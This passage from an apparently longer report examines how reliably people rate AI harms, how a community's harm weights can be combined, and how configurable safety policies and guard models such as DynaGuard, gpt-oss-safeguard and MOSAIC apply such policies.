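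PluriHarms asked people to rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Software that compares the meaning of sentences found seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers judged three of those pairs to be the same request in different words. Across those three pairs, 16.7 percent of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points, and another 12.5 percent differed by 16 to 30.

| Subject of the pair | Rating pairs more than 30 points apart | Average rating of each wording |
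|---|---|---|
| Public facts about a bank's executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

Nearly everyone thought the questions about the bank were harmless, and without them the overall share rises to 23 percent. On the software prompts, many people changed their ratings a lot, but in both directions, so the average hardly changed. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, and one person rated the two prompts 100 and 0. Adding more raters would not remove the difference in averages, because the wording pushed people in the same direction.

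The 16.7 percent figure probably overstates the effect of wording alone. One of the software prompts includes an assurance that the weaknesses will not be exploited, which should lower its rating by the researchers' own criteria. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so some of the differences must be the ordinary variation in people's answers to a repeated question. A better test would compare how much ratings change when a prompt is reworded with how much they change when it is repeated exactly. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, about two of whom moved by at least 15 points between equivalent wordings, but the sample is too small to settle anything.

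The other dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of conversations they had with language models. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 cases in which one person's scores for the same or nearly the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. In more than half of these, the model had given different answers, which people may reasonably score differently. The researchers therefore classified only the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical.

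| Kind of response | What it means | Cases | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person holds no opinion but answers anyway | 25 | Exclude it or count it less |
| Constructed preference | The person builds a view from whatever stands out | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
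| Genuine preference, not yet settled | The person cares but is still undecided | 1 | Use it |

One person gave the same friendly greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers count as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at people who had contradicted themselves. All 25 non-attitudes concerned factual questions or generic exchanges such as greetings. None of the four cases about contested values was a non-attitude, though the researchers classified cases partly by type of content. Someone with no real opinion about how good a reply to a greeting is may still have one about harm.

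Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters are more permissive. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. "Inconsistent" has a special meaning here, however:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within one harm theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

A person who rates a mild question about privacy 10 and a severe one 90 can get a high ratio on privacy, even if they would give the same ratings next week. The result may show only that people who draw sharper distinctions within a theme are more permissive, and it doesn't show that they respond more to wording.

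According to the main text, removing the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. In the appendix's simulated panels of five raters, keeping only the more consistent half flips the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent, and keeping only the less consistent half flips it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, which may be where the main text's figure comes from. Removing half of the raters at random would also flip some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

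PluriHarms also has many borderline prompts, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64 percent of the prompts from the middle three of eleven levels of harm. Verdicts on ordinary requests should therefore flip less often. But the choice of raters can clearly decide a borderline case, and designers can't easily screen raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio.

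### The argument that there is no weight to find

A sceptic can use results like these to argue that a community's weights should not guide a policy at all:

1. A weight has authority only if it expresses something the person holds.
2. What a person holds does not vary with the wording of a question or the day of the week.
3. The weights that surveys elicit do vary with both.
4. So elicited weights lack that authority.

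A person's answers can vary while the weights behind them stay the same. One way to look for something stable behind the answers is to check whether the person's preferences form a circle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent set of scores, because A would have to score higher than itself. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tested the moral choices of 28 people for such circles. All 28 fitted a model in which each person has a single order of preference and sometimes chooses against it by mistake, but picks the option they prefer more than half the time.

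This result counts against the idea that moral choices are chaotic, but it doesn't establish one fixed order. All 28 people's choices also fitted a model in which the order varies from moment to moment but is never circular, and a statistical comparison favoured this model. When the researchers allowed only low error rates, the model with one fixed order fitted poorly.

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, apply similar models to that study's data. Suppose a person ranks three options ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each. They never hold a circular ranking, yet over many choices they pick A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. No fixed weights could describe this person. None of the 28 people in the study showed such a pattern, so for each of them an analyst could find one order that summarises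 the choices reasonably well.

A ranking still gives much less information than an exchange rate, and preference reversals show that even the ranking can depend on the question format. So the claim that elicited weights vary holds, though more for exact rates than for rankings.

### What a person can hold

A view that a person holds can vary from day to day, because people change their minds for good reasons. Some of the patients in York stopped wanting to give smokers lower priority after hearing other people's arguments, and there is at least as much reason to base policy on their later view as on their earlier one. Variation over time is evidence that a person holds no weight only if nothing relevant happened in between.

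Changing the wording is a better test, provided the content stays the same. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* describes an experiment in which people judged how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice in a war. Everyone judged 21 scenarios twice. In one version neither the civilians nor the soldiers were willing participants, and in the other one of the two groups was. The researchers expected people to accept at least as much harm to a group when it was willing, and they concluded that the judgments were rational and coherent. They call the versions "frames", but willingness is a morally relevant fact about the case, so a person who ignored it would be making a mistake. A person can still hold an exchange rate that shifts with such facts.

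Other changes are harder to defend, and researchers disagree about what causes them. Philip Converse (1964) found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Christopher Achen (1975) replied that vague questions could produce the same weak correlations among people with steady opinions. Both explanations could apply to AI harms, because the comparisons are unfamiliar and a unit such as "an act of defamation" is vague.

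Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct many preferences while they answer, from whichever considerations the question brings to mind. In a related account by the political scientist John Zaller, people carry many considerations about an issue and sample from them each time someone asks, so different wordings lead to different samples. A person can then have stable concerns, such as valuing privacy and disliking being refused, without having a rate for trading one against the other. This account fits the evidence better than the idea that people have no stable concerns, and it implies that a range describes a person's weight better than a point does.

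The economist Charles Plott was more optimistic. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and real stakes to find them, so their answers are erratic at first and then settle down. The idea suits shopping, where people buy something, live with it and buy again. It is less promising for AI harms, because a community can see which requests an assistant refuses when it acts on the community's weights, but seldom sees the hospital stays that result from the assistant's answers.

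An experiment could help distinguish the two theories. Half of a group would choose between harms and the other half would fill in missing numbers, and both would then practise on cases with feedback. If Plott is right, the gap between the two halves' exchange rates should close. If people construct a new preference for each question, much of the gap should remain. A closed gap would not be conclusive evidence for Plott, because people who get the same feedback may learn the same answer from it.

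### Whether authority needs a prior preference

The premise that a weight must express something the person already holds deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. Someone who substitutes preferences for values will find the premise obvious, because a survey answer then matters only as a measurement of an existing preference.

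Some judgments have authority because of how people reached them. Jurors don't have a verdict before the trial, and people don't usually respect the verdict less for that reason. A weight that people form after good information and fair discussion could have authority in the same way, even if they constructed it entirely during that process.

This reply doesn't justify every constructed weight. A weight that triples because a designer split one category into four loses its authority, just as a verdict would if it depended on the order in which the lawyers showed their exhibits. The sceptic can therefore draw a narrower conclusion, that a weight lacks authority to the extent that it depends on features of the question that the respondents themselves would call irrelevant.

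Analysts can test whether people hold a stable weight by showing them their conflicting answers. Suppose someone valued a prevented casualty above $614,000 in one format and below it in another. The analyst could ask which answer they stand by, and why. A reason unrelated to the format would give the analyst better grounds for claiming to know the person's weight, while having no preference between the answers would show that the person doesn't hold an exact one.

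### What asking in several ways can rescue

Asking the same people in several formats, and repeating each format, can separate noise from framing. Suppose the format typically multiplies or divides a person's rate by 2, and noise multiplies or divides it by 1.5. If an analyst uses m formats, asks k times in each and averages the logarithms of the rates, the variance of the result is

σ²(format) / m + σ²(noise) / (mk)

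When all twelve answers use a single format, the estimate is typically off by a factor of 2.0, and nearly all of that error comes from the format. Spreading the twelve answers over four formats reduces the typical error to a factor of 1.4. A rate of 400 would then usually be estimated at between about 280 and 580, well above 100, the rate at which the decision about the fasting plan changes.

Some of this takes little extra work. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's questions, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For important datasets, they would add equivalent rewordings of 10 to 15 percent of the questions. In a survey of exchange rates, the rewordings should include the changes that affect weights most, such as switching between choosing and matching, between small and large numbers of victims, and between split and unsplit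 harms.

Analysts can also correct a known bias. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) propose a correction for splitting in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*. They assume that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little toward their real priorities. A simplified version of the idea is

stated weight = (1 − a) · equal share + a · real weight

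where a is how far the person adjusts. Suppose a person gives objective B a weight of 0.55 when it is one of two wholes, and a total of 0.63 when it makes up four of six parts. The equal shares are 0.50 and 0.67, so a is about 0.5 and B's real weight is about 0.60. Pöyhönen's group averages would give an a of roughly zero, which leaves nothing to recover. The correction works only for people whose answers contain some sign of their priorities.

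The averaging formula also assumes what the sceptic denies, that each person holds a rate and the formats err in both directions around it. If there is no such rate, the average depends on which formats the designer included. Reporting the spread across formats is safer. If a hospital stay comes out worse than 100 days of headache in every format, the system should refuse the fasting plan whether or not an exact rate exists. If matching gives 60 and choosing gives 250, the community's answers don't settle whether to refuse the plan, and a larger sample would only measure the disagreement between formats more precisely.

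Consistent answers can also mislead. One person may take "a privacy breach" to mean a leaked email address, while another may think of medical records. Each person's rate could stay the same across formats, but the two rates would differ because they were weighing different harms. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this, and suggest interviews and statistical comparisons between groups. More exact descriptions would help, but they bring back the problem of splitting, since people tend to give more weight to a harm described in detail.

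## From individual weights to a community weight

Even if every member of a community held a stable exchange rate, someone would still have to combine those rates into a single rate for the community. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides this task into three choices: whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers can't leave these choices to the community, because it can't vote on its own membership until someone has decided who may vote.

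The way individual weights are measured can by itself determine the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which rates ranged from −6 percent, where the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, where it counts for nothing. SafetyAnalyst's formula needs such a discount for later effects.

### Who counts as the community

The people who use a system are the easiest to ask, but they aren't always the people it harms. In the fasting example, the people who ask for the plan also get the headaches. When someone asks how phishing scams work, the possible victims are strangers. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive from its occupants, who may like to travel fast while everyone else bears the pollution.

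Including outsiders doesn't guarantee them any influence. Suppose 80 users of an assistant think one leaked address is as bad as 5 refused answers. Another 40 people don't use the assistant but could have their addresses leaked, and they think one leak is as bad as 50 refused answers. Including them raises the mean from 5 to 20 but leaves the median at 5.

Some of the people affected can't answer a survey. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, so adults would normally set the weight on child harm. Other people can speak for them, but then the designer has to choose the spokespeople. Whoever chooses the community's members can also steer the result. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could manipulate a society's combined values even by changing who belongs to it. Survey organisers can easily do this by recruiting where the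 answers they want are common.

### Five rules for one community

Suppose five members say that one hospital stay is as bad as 20, 40, 80, 500 and 5,000 days of headache, respectively, and all accept the other weights in the fasting example. The system gives out the plan if the community's rate is 100 or less.

| Rule | Community's rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,128 | Refuse |
| Mean of the logarithms | 174 | Refuse |
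| Median | 80 | Answer |
| Majority vote on this case | None | Answer, by 3 votes to 2 |
| One member's rate, drawn at random | Any of the five | Answer, with 60 percent probability |

One member's answer of 5,000 contributes 1,000 of the mean of 1,128. If that answer were 50,000, the mean would rise to 10,128 and the mean of the logarithms, converted back to a weight, would rise to 276, while the median would stay at 80. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) groups the mean and the median as rules that choose the value closest to everyone's answers. The median minimises the total distance and the mean minimises the total squared distance, so distant answers pull the mean strongly.

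The mean also depends on the direction of the question. If the five members state how many hospital stays are as bad as one day of headache, their answers are 1/20, 1/40 and so on. The mean of these implies a rate of about 56 headache days per hospital stay, and at that rate the system gives out the plan. The median and the mean of the logarithms give the same rate in both directions.

When members disagree about only one rate, the median and a majority vote lead to the same decision, because the member in the middle is always in the majority. The two methods can conflict when members disagree about two rates. In the next table, each member also sets their own weight for the desired weight loss.

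| Member | Hospital stay | Wanted weight loss | Harm score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −1 | 400 | Refuse |
| B | 400 | −2 | 600 | Refuse |
| C | 50 | −2 | −100 | Answer |
| Median of each weight | 50 | −2 | −100 | Answer |

Two of the three members would refuse, yet a system that uses the median weights would answer. A designer therefore has to decide whether members are voting on weights or on decisions. Voting on decisions also has a drawback, because there may be no single set of weights that is consistent with all the results.

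Medians can be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three people say that a hospital stay is as bad as 1, 10 and 10 privacy breaches respectively, and that a breach is as bad as 10, 1 and 10 days of headache. Both medians are 10, which implies that a stay is as bad as 100 days of headache. But each person's own answers imply that a stay is as bad as 10, 10 and 100 days of headache respectively, and the median of those is 10. Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs*, study how to turn such pairwise rates into one consistent set. They favour a rule that measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the gap between 10 and 20 is as large as the gap between 100 and 200.

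### Consistent members count for more

If the analyst estimates weights from choices, averaging them gives members with larger coefficients unintended extra influence. Suppose one member's coefficients for a privacy breach and a refused answer have sizes 2 and 1, and another's have sizes 0.2 and 0.4. The first member considers a breach twice as bad as a refusal, and the second considers it half as bad. The average coefficients are 1.1 and 0.7, which makes a breach about 1.6 times as bad as a refusal.

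If the analyst first divides each member's coefficients by their sum, the averages are equal and the ratio is 1. In the raw average, the first member had five times as much influence as the second. The second member's coefficients may be smaller only because that member answered more erratically. If erratic raters are also more permissive, as Ghafouri and colleagues report, raw averages will make a policy stricter than the community's members are.

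The community ratio also depends on which coefficient the correction sets to 1. Suppose two people weight a breach at 2 and 0.5 times a refusal. Setting everyone's refusal coefficient to 1 and averaging gives a community ratio of 1.25, while setting the breach coefficient to 1 gives 0.8. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and exponentiating gives 1 in both cases.

### What Harsanyi and Arrow proved

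In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up individual values. He assumed that each member's preferences between risky options follow the standard axioms of expected utility, that the community's preferences do too, and that the community is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that the community's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

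This supports taking the mean of people's weights once they are on a common scale, because an action's score under the mean weights equals the mean of the members' own scores. The other rules can override a unanimous community. Suppose a day of headache has a weight of 1, and an action would cause one hospital stay and one privacy breach but spare people 50 days of headache. One member gives the stay a weight of 100 and the breach a weight of 1, and another member does the reverse. Both would reject the action, because its harms total 101 and its benefits only 50. Taking the mean of the logarithms gives each harm a weight of 10, so the harms total only 20 and the system would go ahead. Medians can fail in the same way.

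Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much each member should count, but choosing a common scale does. Setting a day of headache to 1 for everyone assumes that all members mind headaches equally and differ about hospital stays. Setting a hospital stay to 1 assumes that they mind hospital stays equally and differ about headaches. This is why the mean rate among the five members fell from 1,128 to 56 when the question was reversed. Their choices can't show which assumption is right, because multiplying all of one person's weights by ten doesn't change any of that person's choices.

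The theorem also requires everyone to agree on the probabilities. That is less of a problem for a harm score, because the system supplies one set of probabilities and members provide only the weights.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem applies when a community knows only how its members rank the options. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent community ranking and also meet three modest conditions. The conditions are that the rule follows unanimous preferences, compares any two options using only how members rank those two, and does not simply copy one member.

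Majority voting fails because it can produce a circular ranking, as in an old example that Baum repeats. Suppose one member of a health assistant's community ranks refusing above warning above answering freely. Another ranks warning first, then answering freely, then refusing. A third ranks answering freely first, then refusing, then warning. Majorities prefer refusing to warning, warning to answering freely, and answering freely to refusing.

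Weights contain more information than rankings, but that alone doesn't avoid Arrow's problem. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels doesn't help unless someone can compare those strengths between people. Baum adds another difficulty, which is that some people refuse to make tradeoffs. If one person would ban heavy pollution whatever the consequences and another would ban any limit on driving, their preferences are infinitely strong in opposite directions. A designer can cap both strengths, but the capped values no longer represent what either person said.

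Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether one person's concern about privacy is stronger than another's. Giving everyone's weights the same total is a defensible substitute, but the justification is fairness, much as it is for giving everyone one vote.

### Averaging 1.3 million people

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a working system from the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine players. They estimated a separate set of coefficients for each player, covering 23 features such as the number of girls in a group and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, then took the unweighted mean across players. A car facing a dilemma would score each option with the mean coefficients and choose the highest-scoring one.

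The researchers also proved that once a single model of this kind represents everyone, nearly all common voting rules choose the same winner, the option with the highest score. The averaging therefore matters far more than the choice of voting rule.

One test compared the average model's choices in 3,000 cases with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 percent when there were ten. Averaging is therefore a good shortcut for holding a vote among the models. The test can't show whether the models represent the players, because both sides of the comparison used the same models.

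There is reason to doubt that they do, because players made about 14 choices each, fewer than the number of features. In the researchers' simulations, which had only 10 features, 30 choices per voter identified the right winner 84 percent of the time, and 100 choices did so 92 percent of the time. With fewer choices than features, some set of coefficients will usually predict all of a player's choices correctly, and scaling those coefficients up always improves the fit. Their size, and so the player's influence on the mean, then depends largely on how the software limits them.

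Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 choices may be too few. Some of them also worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that distributes donated food. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees served as the voters, and many answered up to 100 questions. The resulting models predicted about 90 percent of choices. A small group of people who know the subject may therefore yield better weights than a million casual participants, though it leaves more people out.

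### How little a minority can get

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this kind of averaging affects a minority. In its model, a community consists of two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. The model treats each set of weights as an arrow of length one, so nobody gains influence by answering more consistently. The angle between the two groups' arrows measures their disagreement. At 90 degrees the groups disagree about half of all randomly generated pairs of options, and at 180 degrees about every pair.

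The share of disputes that the minority wins is

(angle between the community's and the majority's arrows) / (angle between the minority's and the majority's arrows)

The table applies this formula to minorities of two sizes.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 10% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 9% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 7% |
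| 120° | 67% | 21% | 5% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 2% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and it loses most when the groups disagree most. The model assumes that requests are spread evenly in all directions, but real requests aren't, so an actual minority could do better or worse than these figures.

People who understand the rule can also exaggerate their weights. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always state weights that cancel out the minority's influence. If neither group can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every dispute. Few people in an anonymous survey would know enough to do this, but an organised campaign might.

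Using the median offers some protection against misreporting. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes a classic result by Hervé Moulin on choosing a single number, such as the temperature of an office. If people like a number less the further it is from their favourite, nobody can gain by misstating their favourite when the median is chosen. This remains true if the designer adds fixed votes to shift the result. For example, adding two votes of 400 to the five members' rates would raise the median from 80 to 400 and make the system refuse.

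The protection doesn't extend to weights that must add up to a fixed total. Suppose three members each divide a weight of 1 among three harms, and each gives 0.6 to a different harm and 0.2 to the others. The medians are all 0.2 and add up to only 0.6. Medians also don't help the minority that Feffer and colleagues describe. If there are two groups and everyone within a group gives the same weights, the median of each weight is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

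If one person's weights are drawn at random for each dispute, a 30 percent minority decides 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie about their weights. Feffer and colleagues report the economists' objection that this leaves too much to chance. In a safety system, users can also try again. If the system drew a new member for every request and 30 percent of members would allow an answer, a user who asked ten times would have a 97 percent chance of getting one. Drawing one member per year would prevent this, but that person's weights would then apply to everyone for the whole year.

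### Disagreement about AI requests

Car crashes are very different from the requests that an AI model receives. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li and colleagues had 100 Americans rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts and measured what explained the differences in the ratings. Features of the prompts, such as the kinds of harm involved, explained about 27 percent of the variance. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 percent, or 7 percent when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave somewhat lower ratings, and those who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ones.

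Most of the variance remained unexplained. Some of it must be noise, and some must be differences in values that the questionnaires missed. Sorting people by age, education and politics would therefore not produce communities whose members agree.

The table gives the average errors that Li and colleagues found when predicting individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Fitted to each person | Fitted to the average rating |
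|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnalyst's explicit weights | 0.311 | 0.361 |
| GPT-4.1 with examples of ratings | 0.196 | 0.254 |

Using one standard for everyone adds 0.05 to 0.06 to the error. Using explicit weights instead of GPT-4.1 adds about 0.11, roughly twice as much. With no examples, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.263, so the average opinion of 100 people barely improved its guesses. GPT-4.1 still did better than explicit weights fitted to each individual.

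Explicit weights are therefore poor predictors of what people will call harmful, at least with SafetyAnalyst's features. They still have an advantage over GPT-4.1's predictions, because a community can read and change them.

Fitting weights to the average rating also makes the mean the rule for combining people's ratings, a choice nobody may have discussed. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that alignment methods often combine people's values implicitly. This can hide the views of people who belong to several groups at once. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that existing methods for combining safety labels erase such differences and still leave the labels contradicting one another.

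### Differences between cultures

A sample of Americans can't show how judgments vary across the world. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched more than a thousand records for safety datasets that reported both the demographics and the countries of their raters, and found eight. They assigned raters to cultural zones using the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression.

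In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's cultural zone improved predictions even after the researchers had accounted for demographics. But on average, cultural zone explained only about 5 percent of the remaining differences between raters, so people within a zone still disagree a great deal.

Small average differences can still change verdicts. Saakyan and colleagues used the two scales to group countries into four quadrants, then looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, while all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. In most of the datasets, about 10 percent of items met this definition. In three of the four datasets with more than a hundred such items, the quadrant of traditional,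 survival-oriented countries accounted for more than half of them.

The 10 percent figure is a rough estimate because some items will qualify by chance. An item can qualify if two of three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and none of the three in another do. Under a stricter threshold, the share falls to about 3 percent. Randomly reassigning raters to quadrants and recounting the qualifying items would show how much of either figure is due to chance. The ratings also concern whether content is offensive or unsafe, so they don't show that exchange rates between harms differ by the same amount.

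Developers can't yet fill the gap by asking a language model to imitate raters from other cultures. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models this way, and none reliably beat simply labeling everything unsafe on the one dataset in the test that covered all four quadrants. Models trained on the ratings were more useful for flagging items on which the quadrants might disagree, so that people could review them.

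### Average, spread or separate communities

Averaging makes most sense when people are estimating the same thing. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. Conitzer and colleagues justify their family of rules similarly. If each voter's answer is the truth plus an error, the rules find the most likely true tradeoffs. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that moral questions have no verifiable answer, and that the average often reflects the majority's view. In parts of Europe, for example, the majority is prejudiced against Roma people, and averaging would preserve that prejudice.

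The objection is sound for differences in values, but some disagreement about harms is factual. Two people may give different weights to a hospital stay for a disturbed heart rhythm because one of them doesn't know what the condition involves. The first remedy is to give people better information. Averaging is a good way to reduce the noise in one person's repeated answers, and an analyst should do this before combining answers from different people.

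When members' values differ, the designer can keep each member's weights and count how many members would accept each decision. In the five-member example, suppose only the number of hospital stays varies. All five members would give out the plan if it caused no hospital stays and refuse if it caused more than ten. The community needs a rule only for the cases in between, and it could require more than a bare majority before the system risks a severe harm. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a few models could summarise a population more accurately than a single one.

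A spread can mislead if the analyst reports it only for the whole population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, where 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other choose a certain answer. A model that swapped these figures would match the overall 50 percent exactly but be wrong about both groups. Reporting the spread separately for smaller groups reveals such errors, but each estimate is then based on fewer people.

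Leaving a question to separate communities works best when their typical weights differ clearly and each community bears the consequences of its own choice. The small effects of traits and cultural zones suggest that most disagreement would remain within communities, so each would still need a rule for combining its members' weights. Some harms also affect people outside the community. A community could reasonably set its own tradeoff rate between headaches and weight loss for its members who fast, but it has a much weaker claim to decide how much weight to give phishing, because the victims may live anywhere.

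## Setting an adjustable AI safety policy with community weights

A configurable safety policy defines what an AI system may do, and a deployer or community can adjust it without retraining the model. A games studio may want a model to write violent scenes that a school would forbid, and retraining a large model for each customer would cost too much. Elicited weights could be part of such a policy, but most current policies consist of written rules or switches.

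### Weights, written rules and switches

SafetyAnalyst, with its 28 adjustable numbers, is the clearest example of a policy made of weights, but it is slow. Li and colleagues report that it takes about 6.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.2 seconds for WildGuard on the same hardware.

Communities can supply written rules more easily than numerical weights. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a "safety config", a plain-language description of what the model may and may not say. Their config for a games company allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. On 200 prompts written for five such configs, human judges found that 77 percent of the best model's answers were helpful and followed the config, while 8 percent were helpful but violated it.

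The overall score that Zhang and colleagues compute from such results includes a tradeoff weight. It adds points for helpful answers that follow the config, subtracts points for helpful answers that break it, and counts refusals as zero. One unsafe answer therefore cancels one equally helpful safe answer, a weight that nobody elicited. If a community thought an unsafe answer was ten times as bad as a safe one is good, the same results would score 77 − (10 × 8) = −3, slightly worse than refusing everything.

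Other systems use a separate guard model to check a chatbot's replies against the operator's rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) aims to cover rules that ordinary safety categories miss, such as a ban on giving discounts. It mentions Air Canada, which had to honour refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. On the paper's test of 543 examples, its largest model had an F1 score of 73.1, compared with 13.1 for LlamaGuard3, which Meta built mainly around fixed categories of harm.

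OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two guard models of this kind that anyone can download. They take a policy and the content to judge as input, then output a verdict and reasoning that the developer can inspect. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than these models.

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces written rules with "control tokens", learned lists of numbers that software puts in front of the user's request without changing the model. Each category of content has a handful of tokens, and operators can turn on several categories at once. The researchers tested addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which a deployer might want to block for children. With five tokens per category, the models refused 99.3 to 100 percent of the requests they were supposed to refuse, and wrongly refused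 1.8 to 8.4 percent of the others. The tests covered only two fairly small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

| Form | What the community supplies | What an auditor can read | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (SafetyAnalyst) | Exchange rates, or labelled cases from which to fit them | Every weight and every effect's share of the score | F1 of 81.2 on six public test sets |
| Written rules (DynaGuard) | Rules in ordinary language | The rules and the model's stated reasons | F1 of 73.1 on its own test |
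| Switches (MOSAIC) | A choice of categories, and about 500 checked example requests for each new one | Which categories are on, but not what the tokens mean | 99.3–100% correct refusals in five categories |

The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the three forms. Only the first form requires the community to judge how much of one harm is as bad as another. A switch is either on or off, and a written rule such as "allow some violence" doesn't specify how much benefit would justify more.

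Written rules also have the best evidence of commercial use. OpenAI applies an internal version of its guard model to image and video generation. On subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out relevant content, and the slower guard model then checks it against the policy. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of all computing power. The downloadable version has a smaller role. OpenAI's help page still calls it a research preview, and users have to run it on their own infrastructure. Numerical weights elicited from a community do not seem to be in commercial use anywhere.

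### Whether editing the policy changes the decisions

A community controls a policy only if the system behaves differently when the policy changes. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64 percent of cases, and in 82 percent when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard's largest model did so in 36 percent.

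A likely reason is that guard models learn what forbidden content usually looks like and rely too little on the rules they are given. *SingGuard* (2026) identifies this shortcut and trains against it by showing a model the same content under different rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) measures the equivalent problem for images by changing the policy, keeping the image the same, and checking whether the verdict changes.

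*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten frontier models and five configurable guards and found that they, too, were far from reliable at applying a policy, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Checking each rule separately helped. Small models also do worse when rules are combined. When Peng and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter model written instructions instead of control tokens, it refused 77 percent of the targeted requests with one category switched on, but only 45 percent with four.

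Numerical weights have the advantage that no model has to interpret a change to them. If a community halves the weight on deception, the arithmetic halves every entry for deception in the score. The system can still fail to predict a harm, but it will apply the edited weights to any harm it does predict.

### Asking the public for principles

Developers who have consulted the public about a model's behaviour have mostly asked for principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region but left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical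 and irrelevant ones.

The researchers then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

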